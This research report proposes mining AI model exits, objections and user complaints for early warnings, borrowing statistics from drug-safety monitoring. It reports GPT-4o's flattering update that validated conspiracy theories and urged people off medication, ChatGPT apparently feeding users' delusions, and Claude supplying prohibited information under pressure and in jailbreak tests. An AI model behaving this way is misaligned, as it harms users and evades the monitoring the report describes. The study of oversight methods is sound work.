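# Mining model exits, objections and user complaints for early warning of AI model problems

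## How drug safety finds problems in voluntary reports, and what would change for AI models

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. For decades its main source has been the voluntary report, in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer tells a regulator that something bad happened to someone who had taken a drug. Regulators hold millions of these reports and use fairly simple statistics to find combinations of drug and side effect that deserve a closer look. Developers of AI models can collect similar records, because some models can end a conversation or object to a task, and users can complain about what a model has done. Whether the regulators' statistics would turn these records into useful early warnings is an open question, and the answer depends on why regulators need the statistics.

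### Why trials miss rare harms

Companies design most drug trials to show that a medicine works, and recruit as many patients as that requires. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, reviewed 200 medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. The median standard medicine had been given to 1,708 people before approval, and the median orphan medicine, which treats a rare disease, to 438.

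Trials of this size can miss rare harms. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to the evidence on drug safety, gives the rule of thumb that if a harm never appears in a trial, its true risk could still be as high as three divided by the number of patients. For the median standard medicine, that is about one patient in 570. Harms that also occur without the drug are even harder to detect, because the trial has to show an increase. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a trial needs about 23,500 people in each arm to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of an event that normally affects one person in 1,000, and nearly 118,000 in each arm if the event normally affects one in 5,000.

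Larger trials would solve only part of the problem. As *Safe Drugs Versus Innovative Drugs (Can We Have Both?)* points out, trials usually leave out pregnant women, children, the elderly and people on several other medicines. They also end too early to catch slow effects, and their patients take the drug as directed, while people who later take it at home may not.

### What a voluntary report can establish

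A spontaneous reporting system is a database of voluntary reports about suspected side effects. The largest is VigiBase, which the World Health Organization's drug-monitoring programme established in 1968. It receives reports from over 160 countries, according to the profile *VigiBase* (2026). Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, counted 42.4 million reports in VigiBase at the end of 2025. They found 26.3 million in FAERS, the drug database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and 2.7 million in VAERS, the American system for vaccines.

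In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven databases, including FAERS, that together took in about 6 million reports a year. AEMS publishes reports in real time, whereas the older systems published them quarterly. It also displays data from VAERS, which the FDA manages jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Most of the research literature still refers to FAERS.

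The FDA says that the reports are unverified, that some lack necessary information, and that many are duplicates. When Panajotovikj and Mestres removed the duplicates from FAERS, the number of reports fell from 26.3 million to 20.3 million. A report also doesn't establish that a medicine caused the event, because the cause may be the patient's illness or another medicine. The operators of VAERS accept every report without judging cause, and they warn that a report confirms only that the event happened some time after the vaccine was given.

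Reports are also a poor guide to how often a side effect occurs, because the regulator usually doesn't know how many cases went unreported or how many people took the drug. CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* mentions the COVID-19 emergency as an exception, because officials then had reliable counts of doses. The FDA adds that reporting varies with publicity and with how long a product has been on the market. Payments may also affect reporting. Alvarado (2026), in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*, describes an American government plan of October 2026 that includes paying doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries. The physician Jake Scott, in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, objects that recorded injuries would then rise whether or not actual injuries did.

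### Comparing reports with other reports

Voluntary reports don't show how many patients took a drug, so regulators compare the reports in the database with each other. An analyst finds the share of reports on one drug that mention a given event, such as a bowel obstruction, and the share of reports on all other drugs that mention it. If the drug and the event are unrelated, the two shares should be about equal. Suppose, with invented figures, that bowel obstruction appears in 4% of the reports on one drug and in 1% of the rest. The drug's share is then four times what one would expect, and pharmacologists call such an excess disproportionality.

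The comparison works without sales figures because a popular drug collects more reports of every kind, so each event's share of that drug's reports does not change. This is also true of a drug whose users are unusually keen to report. The comparison fails when something raises reporting of just one event, as a newspaper story about a single side effect can.

Analysts run this comparison across whole databases. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 8,485 drugs and 24,537 event terms in the four databases they studied, which makes about 208 million possible pairs, although many never occur. They flagged a pair when it had at least five reports and the 95% confidence interval (the plausible range) for the ratio of the two shares was entirely above one. With so many pairs tested, some will be flagged by chance and others because of how people report.

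In this report, an alert is a statistical flag that nobody has yet examined, and a signal is an alert that has survived review and deserves investigation or action. The field uses "signal" more loosely. Panajotovikj and Mestres call their flagged pairs "signals of disproportionate reporting", though these are alerts by this definition, and the FDA posts lists of "potential signals" under the title *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

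The vaccine RotaShield shows how much work it takes to get from the first reports to a conclusion. American regulators licensed it in August 1998 to protect infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. According to the review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the trials had found a few cases of intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself, but no statistically significant risk. Officials therefore asked for monitoring after the launch. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* recorded 15 cases by 7 July 1999. The CDC compared these with an estimated 1.5 million doses and noted that unvaccinated infants also develop the condition. It recommended a pause while it collected more data, and the manufacturer stopped distribution.

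The investigations that followed compared vaccinated with unvaccinated infants. In October 1999 the government's advisory committee on vaccines concluded that the risk was real and withdrew its recommendation, as the CDC announced. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the harm at one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. RotaShield was a three-dose vaccine, so 1.5 million doses reached at least 500,000 infants and should have caused at least 50 to 100 extra cases. VAERS caught only a fraction of them, but that was enough to start the inquiry, partly because officials were already watching for intussusception. Disproportionality statistics are used to find pairs of products and events that nobody has thought to watch.

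### From medicines to models

Tests can miss rare problems in AI models, just as drug trials can miss rare side effects. If a behaviour never appears in 10,000 test conversations (an invented figure), it could still occur in about one conversation in 3,300, and a widely used product would then produce it many times a day. The table pairs the parts of drug safety with their counterparts in a developer's logs.

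| Drug safety | AI logs |
|---|---|
| A voluntary report | A report: one logged exit, objection or complaint, counted once after removal of duplicates |
| The drug | The exposure: what the report may be about, such as a task category or a model version |
| The side effect | The event: the coded reason for the report |
| The doctor, patient or company that reports | The model itself, or a user |
| The number of people who took the drug | The denominator: the number of conversations in which a report could have arisen |

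An exit is a model's choice to end or leave a conversation or task. An objection is a model's recorded disagreement with or concern about a task, whether or not the model continues. A complaint comes from a user and can be anything from a thumbs-down to a written account.

The analogy with drug safety is looser than a table can show, because the model's role varies. When users complain about a new model version, the version corresponds to the drug and the users to the patients. When a model repeatedly exits one kind of task, the task corresponds to the drug, and the model is both the patient and the reporter.

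The alerts are meant to find misbehaviour by a model, changes in what people use it for, and categories of task that appear to distress it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case of misbehaviour that came to light through complaints. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. No formal reporting system was needed, because the failure was widespread and often funny enough to spread on social media. Dai and colleagues worry about failures that affect only a small group of users and aren't funny enough to spread this way.

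As an example of a change in use, they cite an analysis of ChatGPT's forum on Reddit. Posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to increase substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and an observer could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. A developer would want to know this even if nobody had misbehaved, because a model that people consult about their marriages needs different tests from one they use to write code.

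Distress is the most contentious of the three. It is uncertain whether an AI model can be distressed, and counting exits won't settle the question. But a developer has reason to investigate when exits cluster around one kind of task, because the cluster has a cause even if models can't be distressed. Training may have instilled an aversion by accident, for example, or a group of users may be behaving abusively.

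Three differences from drug safety will affect how the statistics carry over to AI models. The most helpful is that a developer knows its denominators. It can count the conversations in each task category and compute exits per 10,000 of them. Regulators compare drug reports only with other reports mainly because they lack such counts. An academic or regulator who receives only the reports about an AI model is in roughly the same position as the FDA with drugs. Dai and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that the Reddit posts cannot establish how common emotional use is without data on actual usage. Even the developer cannot tell from a denominator how many dissatisfied users kept quiet.

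A developer can also replay a case by running the logged inputs again, on the same or another model version, to see whether the behaviour recurs. The CDC needed large field investigations to estimate what would have happened to infants without RotaShield. For many reports about a model, a few hundred reruns may roughly answer the equivalent question.

The remaining difference is a handicap, because one model may file most of the reports. Among FAERS reports with a known reporter type, excluding those for COVID-19 vaccines, Panajotovikj and Mestres attribute 53.4% to consumers and 25% to physicians, so the reports come from many people with different habits and reasons for reporting. A thousand exits by one model version are closer to a thousand reports from a single doctor. They may all reflect one quirk of training, and a formula that treats them as independent evidence will give far too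 much confidence. A new version makes this worse because the exposure and the reporter change on the same day.

### Proposals for drug-style monitoring of AI

Several recent papers propose that AI oversight borrow from pharmacovigilance, though nobody appears to have published a disproportionality analysis of a model's exit logs. Dai and colleagues come closest with "aggregated individual reporting", which is based partly on VAERS. People affected by a particular AI system would report bad experiences, an administrator would pool the reports over time, and certain patterns would lead to action. In their speculative ChatGPT example, OpenAI collects transcripts and comments from users and restores the previous version after finding evidence of widespread, dangerous flattery.

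Dai and colleagues know of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI. Public incident databases mostly collect news stories about AI systems of any kind. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws, tend to deal with each flaw separately. Clio, a tool from the developer Anthropic, sorts samples of all conversations into clusters, whether or not anyone was unhappy with them. Dai and colleagues identify a real gap, but their reporters are people, not models, and their worked examples leave out how to aggregate the reports, the step that would need the statistics.

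*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, October 2026) criticizes developers for testing their systems as if every user were a typical adult. It proposes outside evaluation in three tiers, with simulated users, expert testers and continuous monitoring after release. The monitoring tier adapts pharmacovigilance and gives each age group its own baseline, because a jump in session length might mean healthy interest in adults and dependency in teenagers. That is a sound reason to split the data by age before comparing anything. The escalation rule puts severity ahead of the number of incidents, so one grave case can trigger action where many mild ones would not. Disproportionality statistics need several reports before they can flag anything, so a working system would probably need both methods. The paper offers a design without data, does not specify how far a group must rise above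 its baseline before anyone should act, and does not use model exits.

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue for monitoring a model by capability, such as summarising or translating, instead of task by task. They imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally flag missing information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. Pooling the flags shows that the model drops information when its input is too long. Their scheme relies on automated checks and human review of flagged cases rather than on voluntary reports, but exit logs can have the same problem. If a developer defines exposures by tasks that are too narrow, a real excess of exits can be spread across categories that each look normal.

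## What model exits, objections and user complaints record

Model exits, objections and user complaints each leave out different things. A model exits under rules that the developer wrote. Objections usually appear in the text of ordinary replies, so someone has to look for them. A complaint exists only if a user took the trouble to make it.

### Claude's conversation-ending tool

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat product. Anthropic presented this as exploratory work on AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. In tests before release, Opus 4 had shown what the company called apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations when it could. This happened mainly when users persisted after Claude had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect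 them.

Claude may exit as a last resort, when several attempts at redirection have failed and a productive conversation no longer seems possible. It may also exit when the user asks. Anthropic directs it not to exit when users may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) reports that the tool's instructions also required Claude to warn the user first. A user who had asked for the exit had to confirm that they understood it was permanent. An exit closes only that conversation, and the user can start another at once or edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch.

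Because the model exits only as a last resort, an exit log misses every conversation that the user abandoned earlier. Conversations about suicide should produce very few exits however badly they go, so a low count there doesn't show that they are going well. Exits at the user's request need a separate code because they may reflect only curiosity about the feature, as in Anthropic's own illustration, where a user asks for a demonstration. Users can branch off from a closed conversation, so one dispute can produce several exits.

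The tool now also enforces a rule about users' conduct. Anthropic's usage policy now bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the company's models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). The rule, which took effect on 12 November 2026, still allows ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and model testing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that ending the conversation remains Anthropic's primary response on its chat product, Claude.ai, and its programming tool, Claude Code. Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users for such behaviour.

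Claude.ai and Claude Code have the exit tool, though it is less clear which current models can use it there. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also applies to businesses that build Claude into their own software and to customers who use it through cloud providers. Abuse in those settings violates the policy but may not leave an exit in any log, so the denominator of an exit rate should include only conversations where the model had the tool.

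Anthropic has not published how often Claude exits. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, found no figures from the 2025 launch or the new policy, and points out that nobody can check the company's assurance that the vast majority of users will never see an exit. Anthropic does release other enforcement data, such as the 1.45 million account bans it reported for July to December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). It could publish a count of exits, split by product and month, alongside that number.

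Microsoft's Bing Chat ended conversations before Claude did, and for different reasons. Ensign and colleagues trace its exits to an automated classifier and to instructions to stop responding when an exchange became tense or confrontational. Users complained that it ended conversations too often, and Ensign and colleagues suspect that Microsoft used the feature mainly to avoid controversial output. A log that mixed the classifier's exits with the model's own would have reflected Microsoft's caution as much as the model's behavior.

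Auren, a subscription app for personal growth that runs on Claude, lets its model block a user for a period the model chooses, up to permanently. The length of the block is a rough measure of the exit's severity, which Claude's all-or-nothing exits don't provide.

### What models leave when they can

Researchers have no public exit log to study, so they have had to create exits experimentally. Ensign and colleagues, who call an exit a "bail", gave models three ways to leave a conversation. A model could call a tool that ended the conversation, write a set phrase that did the same, or answer a temporary question, inserted by the researchers, about whether it wanted to leave. The order of the answer options can affect the model's choice, so the researchers tried both orders.

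The conversations came from two collections of real chats. WildChat contains a million conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. ShareGPT contains about 95,000 ChatGPT conversations that users posted on a website. To limit costs, the team used a quarter of WildChat's English conversations and three models that anyone can download: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-2b and GLM-4-32B. Each model wrote a new reply to every user message, with the earlier part of the original conversation as context. The researchers then calculated the percentage of conversations in which the model left at any point.

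The exit rate ranged from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model, the method and the dataset. Ensign and colleagues believe these figures are too high. One reason is that another model had written the earlier replies in these conversations, which raised exit rates up to fourfold in a separate test. The researchers can't fully explain this effect. GPT-4's stock apology, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", may account for some of it, because other models often left after reading it, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's more varied replies had a similar effect. Asking the model directly also produced false exits, which inflated the rates for that method by about 22%. With both corrections, the range falls to between 0.06% and 7%. The fourfold correction is the largest that the evidence supports, so the true rates could be higher.

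Even the corrected range spans a factor of more than 100. An exit rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model and method that produced it, and a developer that changes the model, the method or the wording of the instructions needs a new baseline. Even at the low end of 0.06%, a hypothetical product with 10 million conversations a day would log 6,000 exits a day. Claude's exit rate is presumably well below the rates for these models, because they could leave at any time and Claude may leave only as a last resort.

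To find out why models left, the team examined 8,319 exits by Qwen2.5-7B from WildChat conversations, along with short "journals" in which the model gave its reasons. They grouped the conversations with OpenClio, an open-source version of Anthropic's clustering tool. The groups included the expected harmful requests and abusive users, but also users who pretended to be the assistant, requests for pictures, which the model can't produce, and disgusting descriptions, such as one of a six-month-old tuna sandwich. Qwen sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, writing that it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. Strong emotion could also make it leave, even when the subject was writer's block.

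A monitoring system could use this taxonomy as a first draft of its event codes. The taxonomy also shows that exits can indicate more than distress. A run of exits after corrections would suggest that the model makes too many errors, and a run after requests for pictures would show that people had started to want something new. The model's stated reason for exiting is weaker evidence than the conversation, because such self-reports can be unreliable, as Ensign and colleagues acknowledge. A developer should store the reason and the conversation separately.

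The exits also included 728 conversations about fish dying from farts, probably all from a single user. Counting each conversation separately would have suggested a strong association between fish and exits. The log should therefore show when many reports come from the same account.

Ensign and colleagues used the taxonomy, along with categories from an existing set of harmful requests, to build BailBench, a test of 1,630 single messages in 163 categories. A language model drafted the messages and the researchers edited them. Each model answered every message ten times for each exit method. The median exit rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for models with downloadable weights. These rates don't measure how often models exit in everyday use, because 1,460 of the messages concern harm and the researchers wanted to cover both rare and common situations.

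BailBench also leaves out the cases Anthropic designed its tool for, abusive users and repeated demands, which can't fit into a single message. BailBench is useful for monitoring because its messages never change. If exits rise after a new version comes out, a developer can run BailBench on the old and new versions to get some idea of whether the model or its users changed.

### What exits add to refusals

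When models may exit only as a last resort, refusals are far more common than exits, and a developer can detect refusals with a classifier. Exits are worth collecting only if they provide information that refusals do not. Ensign and colleagues estimate that the models exited without refusing in 0 to 13% of the real conversations, depending on the model and the method.

For two of the three methods, this is an approximation. A model that calls the exit tool often writes nothing else, so its output doesn't show whether it would have refused. The researchers ran the same prompt without the tool, measured how often the model did not refuse, and multiplied that rate by how often it left when it had the tool. Suppose a model refuses a prompt half the time and leaves half the time. The formula gives 25% for exits without refusal. The real figure could be zero, if the model leaves only when it would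 otherwise have refused, or 50%, if it leaves only when it would have complied.

Tests with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into dropping its restrictions, provide firmer evidence. The researchers put jailbreaks before the BailBench messages and gave them to two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Refusals fell, but exits tended to rise. The rate of exits without refusal rose from 0–2% to as much as 34%. With versions of Qwen3-8B whose internals had been altered to suppress refusals, the rate rose from 3% to as much as 31%, though only for some versions and exit methods.

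If larger models behave in the same way, a successful jailbreak would lead to fewer logged refusals and more logged exits. A developer who watched only refusals would see what looked like an improvement. This is probably the best practical argument for logging exits, but it needs testing on a current model under Anthropic's restrictive rules, which require the model to exhaust other options before it leaves. Ensign and colleagues also compared refusal and exit rates across many models and found no clear relationship, but their statistical tests were inconclusive.

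An exit tool may also affect conversations that the model doesn't leave. *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse* (Mehta, 2026) tested this with 24 scripts in which a user keeps up some form of pressure for five to eight messages. The scripts were run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without an exit tool, whose instructions paraphrased Anthropic's. Another instance of the same model then scored all 208 conversations without being told which ones had included the tool.

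| Type of conversation | Exits when the tool was available |
|---|---|
| User asks Claude to end the chat | 12 of 12 |
| Persistent harmful requests | 8 of 16 |
| Unproductive loop, such as endless "ping" messages | 2 of 8 |
| Rude but focused on a task | 2 of 12 |
| Verbal abuse | 0 of 16 |
| Claims of authority ("you exist to serve me") | 0 of 12 |
| Emotional dependency | 0 of 12 |
| User in distress who begs Claude to stay | 0 of 8 |

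Claude mostly followed its instructions on when to leave, which suggests that its exits partly measure how well it obeys its rules. The exception is verbal abuse. Letting Claude leave abusive conversations is a main purpose of the tool, but Claude never left one. Claude also stayed in all eight conversations with users in distress, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if Claude left 30% of such conversations, it would stay through eight in a row about one time in 17.

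Having the exit tool also made Claude somewhat more appeasing where the pressure was greatest. On a five-point scale, appeasement scores rose by 0.47 points for verbal abuse and 0.44 for harmful requests, but the confidence intervals run from just above zero to about 0.9. The average change across all categories could be zero. Even so, complaints from before and after a developer introduces an exit tool may not be strictly comparable.

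In two of the 16 conversations with harmful requests, Claude supplied the prohibited information and stayed, which is a more serious problem for monitoring. These were arguably the worst failures in the experiment, and neither would appear in an exit log. The users would have had no reason to complain either, because they got what they wanted. Exits and complaints can reveal some kinds of misbehaviour, but a developer needs other monitoring to catch harmful results when the model doesn't exit or object and the user is satisfied.

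So far, exit logs come largely from one company. In May 2026, Mehta knew of no publicly documented equivalent from OpenAI, Google or Meta.

### Objections, mostly buried in replies

Software can count exits because each one produces a tool call. When a model raises a concern but continues the task, the objection appears only in the text of its reply, and may take up half a sentence of a long one.

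Anthropic encourages objections of this kind in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from its models and which it uses in training. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes a passage under which Claude should act as a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation". Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it must make clear that it is doing so and must not quietly hand over poor work while implying that this is its best. It may keep its reasons to itself.

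This kind of transparency helps anyone who collects objections, because a model that hides its reluctance leaves no objection to collect. The freedom to withhold reasons is less helpful, because an objection without a reason includes an exposure (the task) but no event. A reviewer then has to infer the event from the conversation or record it as unknown.

Anthropic also asks its models for their views. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, covers automated interviews about the model's circumstances, consultation with versions saved during training, and Claude's own review of the alignment assessment. Opus 5 gave higher priority than earlier models to having channels for input, such as being consulted about its successor and having Anthropic consider its notes on training.

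The card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, recorded similar wishes in April. *Model Welfare*, a summary of that card, reports that the model wanted a tool for ending conversations and some say in its training and deployment, but no veto. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as Mehta quotes it, also found that in most cases the model would rather try to help abusive users than leave. This fits Mehta's experiment, which recorded no exits under verbal abuse, and is a reason not to read a low exit count as contentment.

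These interviews and consultations resemble a survey more than a system of voluntary reports. Anthropic chooses the questions and how often to ask them, so the number of concerns about a topic depends heavily on how many questions covered it. Most of the interviews also take place before the public has used the model. The results could suggest which concerns to look for in ordinary use, but a developer should keep them out of the counts.

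A developer could find objections in ordinary conversations by running a classifier over the model's replies, much as Ensign and colleagues did for refusals. The classifier would make mistakes, and it might count more objections from a new model version just because that version was blunter. Alternatively, the developer could give the model a tool for filing a concern without leaving the conversation. Each use would produce a clean, dated record, and the model could choose a reason from a list. Such a tool might change the model's behaviour, as the exit tool perhaps did, and models might use it too freely. Unlike the tool, the classifier would also work on old conversations, which would give the developer a baseline.

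### Complaints from users

ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an entry in an archive of company policies, lists e-mail and the thumbs-down button as ways to report harmful, biased or inaccurate output to Anthropic. When Claude ends a conversation, the user also sees a "Give feedback" button, which Anthropic encourages people to use if the exit surprised them. If they do, there will be both a model exit and a user complaint from the same conversation. A developer should link them, because if a kind of task produces many such pairs, the model probably exits it too readily.

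A thumbs-down identifies the exact reply the user disliked, so the developer knows which model version wrote it. On its own, it doesn't record the reason, and people press the same button for a wrong date and for dangerous medical advice. Written reports can include the reason, but they take more effort and will be rarer.

Some problems develop over many replies, so there is no single reply for a user to mark. Dai and colleagues describe Reddit threads about severe mental health crises involving "spiritual delusions" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused. Many of these had gone on for weeks and seemed to come from long patterns of interaction. They imagine someone reporting that a model has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks. The partner is unlikely to press thumbs-down, and the person making the report can't, because they aren't the one using the model.

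Public posts can capture such stories because anyone can post. The people posting may also know things that a developer's testers don't. Dai and colleagues found that posts about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 included observations from people who used it for specialised quantitative work. Other posts came from users who had tried to provoke an alarming or funny answer, so those posts are closer to amateur safety testing than to complaints about normal use.

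Users also post about exits. Mehta mentions discussions on Reddit, Hacker News and X in which some users objected that Claude had ended conversations over ordinary disagreements, but stresses that these accounts are not representative. Many posts omit the full conversation or the model version, so nobody can replay the case or tell whether the same user has already complained through the app.

The response to complaints may also depend on where people make them. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI acted quickly on the flattery partly because likes and reposts on Twitter pooled the complaints and showed how many people agreed. The accounts of delusions appeared mainly as individual stories on Reddit and in magazines, and did not bring as decisive a response. They acknowledge that this explanation is speculative and that the delusions were probably harder to fix.

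### Who collects reports and what makes them act

Aggregated individual reporting, which Dai and colleagues propose, requires several decisions before the first report arrives, including who should run it. A developer knows when it changed the product, can gather more data quickly and can fix the problem itself. But it can also ignore the results or define the system's scope so narrowly that it excludes awkward reports. An organisation that buys the product, such as a hospital, can change its own guidelines and put pressure on the supplier.

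An outside body such as a charity or a government agency sees little beyond the reports, but it can go to the press or to court. It may struggle to raise money, and the developer may not respond. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos. YouTube discussed the study publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm in response.

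The company that operates a product keeps the log of model exits, and outsiders depend on what it publishes. That company is usually the developer, although another business, such as the maker of Auren, can build its own exit tool and keep its own records. Anyone, however, can set up a form to collect user complaints.

Dai and colleagues suggest that a reporting system could also accept reports from people other than users, such as users' friends and families or patients whose doctors use an AI product. The operator also has to decide how to publicise the system, because a button beside every reply will attract different people from an advertisement on social media.

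A report can cover one reply or weeks of conversation. It may include the full transcript, the reporter's age or location, and an opinion on how serious the problem is. Extra questions discourage people from reporting, but some answers are useful enough to justify asking. For example, COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, chiefly in younger men, but in the first case reports it only appeared to be common overall. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have confirmed which group was at risk sooner if they had split the reports in VAERS, the US vaccine safety database, by demographic group from the start.

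The operator should also decide in advance what result will lead to action. Dai and colleagues contrast rigorous statistical tests, which limit the chance of a false alarm, with looser methods such as grouping similar reports and reading them. Their examples show how much this decision depends on the system.

| System | Who runs the reporting | Who reports | What a report holds | What triggers action |
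|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines (VAERS) | CDC and FDA | People who received the vaccine | Vaccine, event and demographic details | An event is more frequent in reports than its baseline |
| A bank's loan algorithm (hypothetical) | A non-profit organisation | Loan applicants | Demographic details and a claim of discrimination | A test finds a group with a disproportionate rate of harm |
| An AI tool that writes up medical consultations | The hospital system that uses it | Healthcare workers | Free-text notes, the tool's text and the edits to it | A type of error emerges that could affect patients |

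In every row, the trigger is a pattern across reports, so someone has to build in a way to pool them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau runs a large database of complaints about financial companies and forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from analysing those complaints together, although academics have found troubling patterns in the same data. A developer that responds to each thumbs-down individually could miss a pattern in the same way.

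### A minimum record for one report

Dai and colleagues let whoever runs the system decide what a report contains. But a search for disproportionality requires each report to include an exposure and an event, and duplicates must be recognisable. The record proposed below meets these requirements and adds a few details whose absence would have caused trouble in the cases described so far.

| Field | What to enter | Why it matters |
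|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | A number for the report and one for the conversation, with a link to the original if the user edited a message and branched off | Reveals duplicates and connects an exit with a complaint about it |
| Time | When someone or something filed the report, and when the behaviour began if that was earlier | Places the report before or after a release |
| Kind and route | Exit, objection or complaint, and whether it came through a tool, classifier, button, message or public post | Keeps a classifier's exits apart from a model's own |
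| Account | A pseudonym for the user, with an age group if the user has agreed to give one | Reveals a cluster that comes from one person |
| Model and product | Model version, product and version of the instructions on exits | Allows comparison between versions |
| Exposure | Task category, judged from the conversation before the report | Allows comparison between kinds of task |
| Event | The coded reason, and whether the model, the user or a reviewer supplied it | Allows comparison between reasons, and shows how far to trust each one |
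| Circumstances | Whether the user asked for the exit, and whether the model had already refused | Separates demonstrations from real exits, and exits with refusals from those without |
| Evidence | The location of the stored conversation, or a note that none exists | Allows review and replay |

Developers can fill in most of these fields automatically for exits. A thumbs-down will usually lack a reason, and a public post may lack the model version, the account and the conversation. Missing fields should be marked "unknown", because nobody could later tell a guess from a fact. The transcript is the most useful item for an investigator, but it is also the most sensitive for the user, so the record should hold only its location. The developer can then restrict access to the conversation or delete it and still count the report.

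## Turning logs into counts and first ratios

An invented developer has collected 100,000 reports from 100 million conversations. One of its task categories, writing messages for a negotiation, accounts for 200,000 conversations and 400 reports. One of its event codes, "asked to deceive a third party", appears in 1,000 reports across all kinds of task. Twelve reports have both that task category and that event code. All figures about this developer are invented, including those in the variations below.

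Deception appears in 1% of all reports, so 400 reports should include about four such cases if the task makes no difference. Twelve is three times as many. This ratio depends on earlier decisions about what the categories are, which category each transcript belongs to and which reports are duplicates. A mistake in any of these can create a false excess or hide a real one.

### Choosing exposures and events

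Some exposures, such as the model version, come straight from the log. Assigning a task category requires judging what the conversation was for, and identifying an event requires judging what went wrong. Users and models describe the same problem in different words, so a developer has to translate the free text into a fixed set of codes before counting the problems.

Drug regulators do this with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, first released in 1999. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025) describes its five levels, which run from very specific phrases to 27 broad classes such as infections. The US National Library of Medicine lists about 78,000 of the specific phrases in one version. These are grouped under 26,180 "preferred terms", then 1,737 groups, 337 larger groups and the 27 classes.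 A coder only has to choose a specific phrase, because MedDRA already links it to the levels above.

A developer could manage with far fewer codes and perhaps three levels. For example, a broad class called "deception" could include the code "asked to deceive a third party", which could cover phrases such as "the user wants me to lie to a supplier".

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) treats two terms as synonyms if someone reporting a single case, without a specialist's help, might not know which one to use. By that test, a developer should merge the codes "asked to deceive a third party" and "asked to mislead someone outside the conversation", because a coder with one transcript could pick either.

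The list also has to grow. MedDRA normally changes twice a year, and the version of 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19. According to O'Hare and colleagues, its maintainers added 68 in a special release that April. A developer will face the same problem when a new feature brings a new kind of complaint, but it can rerun the coder on stored conversations. If it doesn't, the count for a new code will seem to jump from zero on the day the code is introduced.

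### How broad a category should be

Suppose the invented developer had put negotiation messages into a larger category, business writing, with 10,000 reports. If the other 9,600 reports mention deception at the usual rate, about 107 reports in the category will mention it instead of the expected 100, an excess of 7% that nobody would notice.

If the developer had instead split negotiation messages by industry into 20 categories of 20 reports each, the expected count of deception reports in each category would be 0.2. Most categories would contain one deception report or none, and an analyst looking at any one category would see nothing to investigate.

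A table of counts can be mostly empty when its categories are too fine. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) used 55,177 FDA cases that mentioned 4,668 drugs and 9,168 preferred terms for events. Those drugs and terms form about 43 million possible pairs, so nearly all of the pairs must have no cases. Grouping the same data into 1,061 drug classes and 337 event groups reduces the number of possible pairs to about 358,000.

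Researchers disagree about the best level for screening. The European Medicines Agency reports that preferred terms, the second most specific level, work well both for catching real side effects and for avoiding false alarms. But *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*, from 2009, found that broader groups could do better, because they increased the percentage of flagged drug and side effect pairs that were missing from the drug's label but were supported by other evidence. The alerts were vaguer, though, and analysts had to look inside each group to find the terms responsible.

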